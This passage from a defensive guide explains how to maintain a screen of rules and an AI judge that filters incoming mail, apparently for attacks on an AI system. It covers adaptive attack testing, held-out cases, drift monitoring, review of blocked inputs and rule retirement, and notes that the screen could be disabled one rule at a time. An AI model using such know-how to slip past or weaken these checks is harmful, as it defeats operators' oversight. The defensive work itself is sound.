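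Collecting attacks that worked on strong models also helps. In a public competition that NIST helped to analyse, these attacks were particularly likely to work on weaker models too, but the reverse wasn't true. The builder should keep some cases away from whoever trains the classifier. The builder should also repeat the adaptive test with the same budget after any major change, because passing the regression set shows only that known faults haven't returned.

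**Drift** is a gradual change in the text that the screen receives, for example when the company gains Portuguese customers or a supplier redesigns its invoices. The operator can watch for it by tracking the share of texts flagged for each source and language. If the screen normally flags about 50 of the day's 5,000 emails, a rise to 60 is unremarkable, but the operator should investigate a rise to 150. The operator should also investigate a fall to five, because part of the mail may be bypassing a layer.

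The screen itself can also change, particularly if another company hosts the judge. Running the same 200 saved texts through the screen every day shows whether its verdicts have changed. If they haven't, but the flagged share of incoming mail has risen, the cause is a change in the mail.

**Reviewing blocked inputs** shows the operator which rules cause false alarms. Appeals alone are biased evidence, because people complain about a missing invoice but may never notice a missing newsletter. A reviewer can read every message that a new rule blocks in its first weeks, then a random sample. For each message, the reviewer should record the rule that blocked it and their decision.

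**Changing or retiring a rule** should depend on what the screen would do without it. There seem to be no tested criteria for this, but the following are reasonable:

- If the false alarms have something in common, such as a supplier's standard footer, narrow the rule.
- If they don't, let the rule send texts to the judge instead of blocking them.
- If a rule hasn't matched anything for months, test it first, since a change in text preparation may have broken it.
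- Retire a rule if it causes false alarms and the other layers catch every attack that it catches, both in the regression set and in recent mail.

A working rule that never matches adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to remove it. Before removing any other rule, the operator can leave it in logging mode for a few weeks to see which attacks would have got through. On a screen without an off switch, removing a rule needs the same authority as lowering the minimum level of protection, because otherwise someone could disable the screen one rule at a time.
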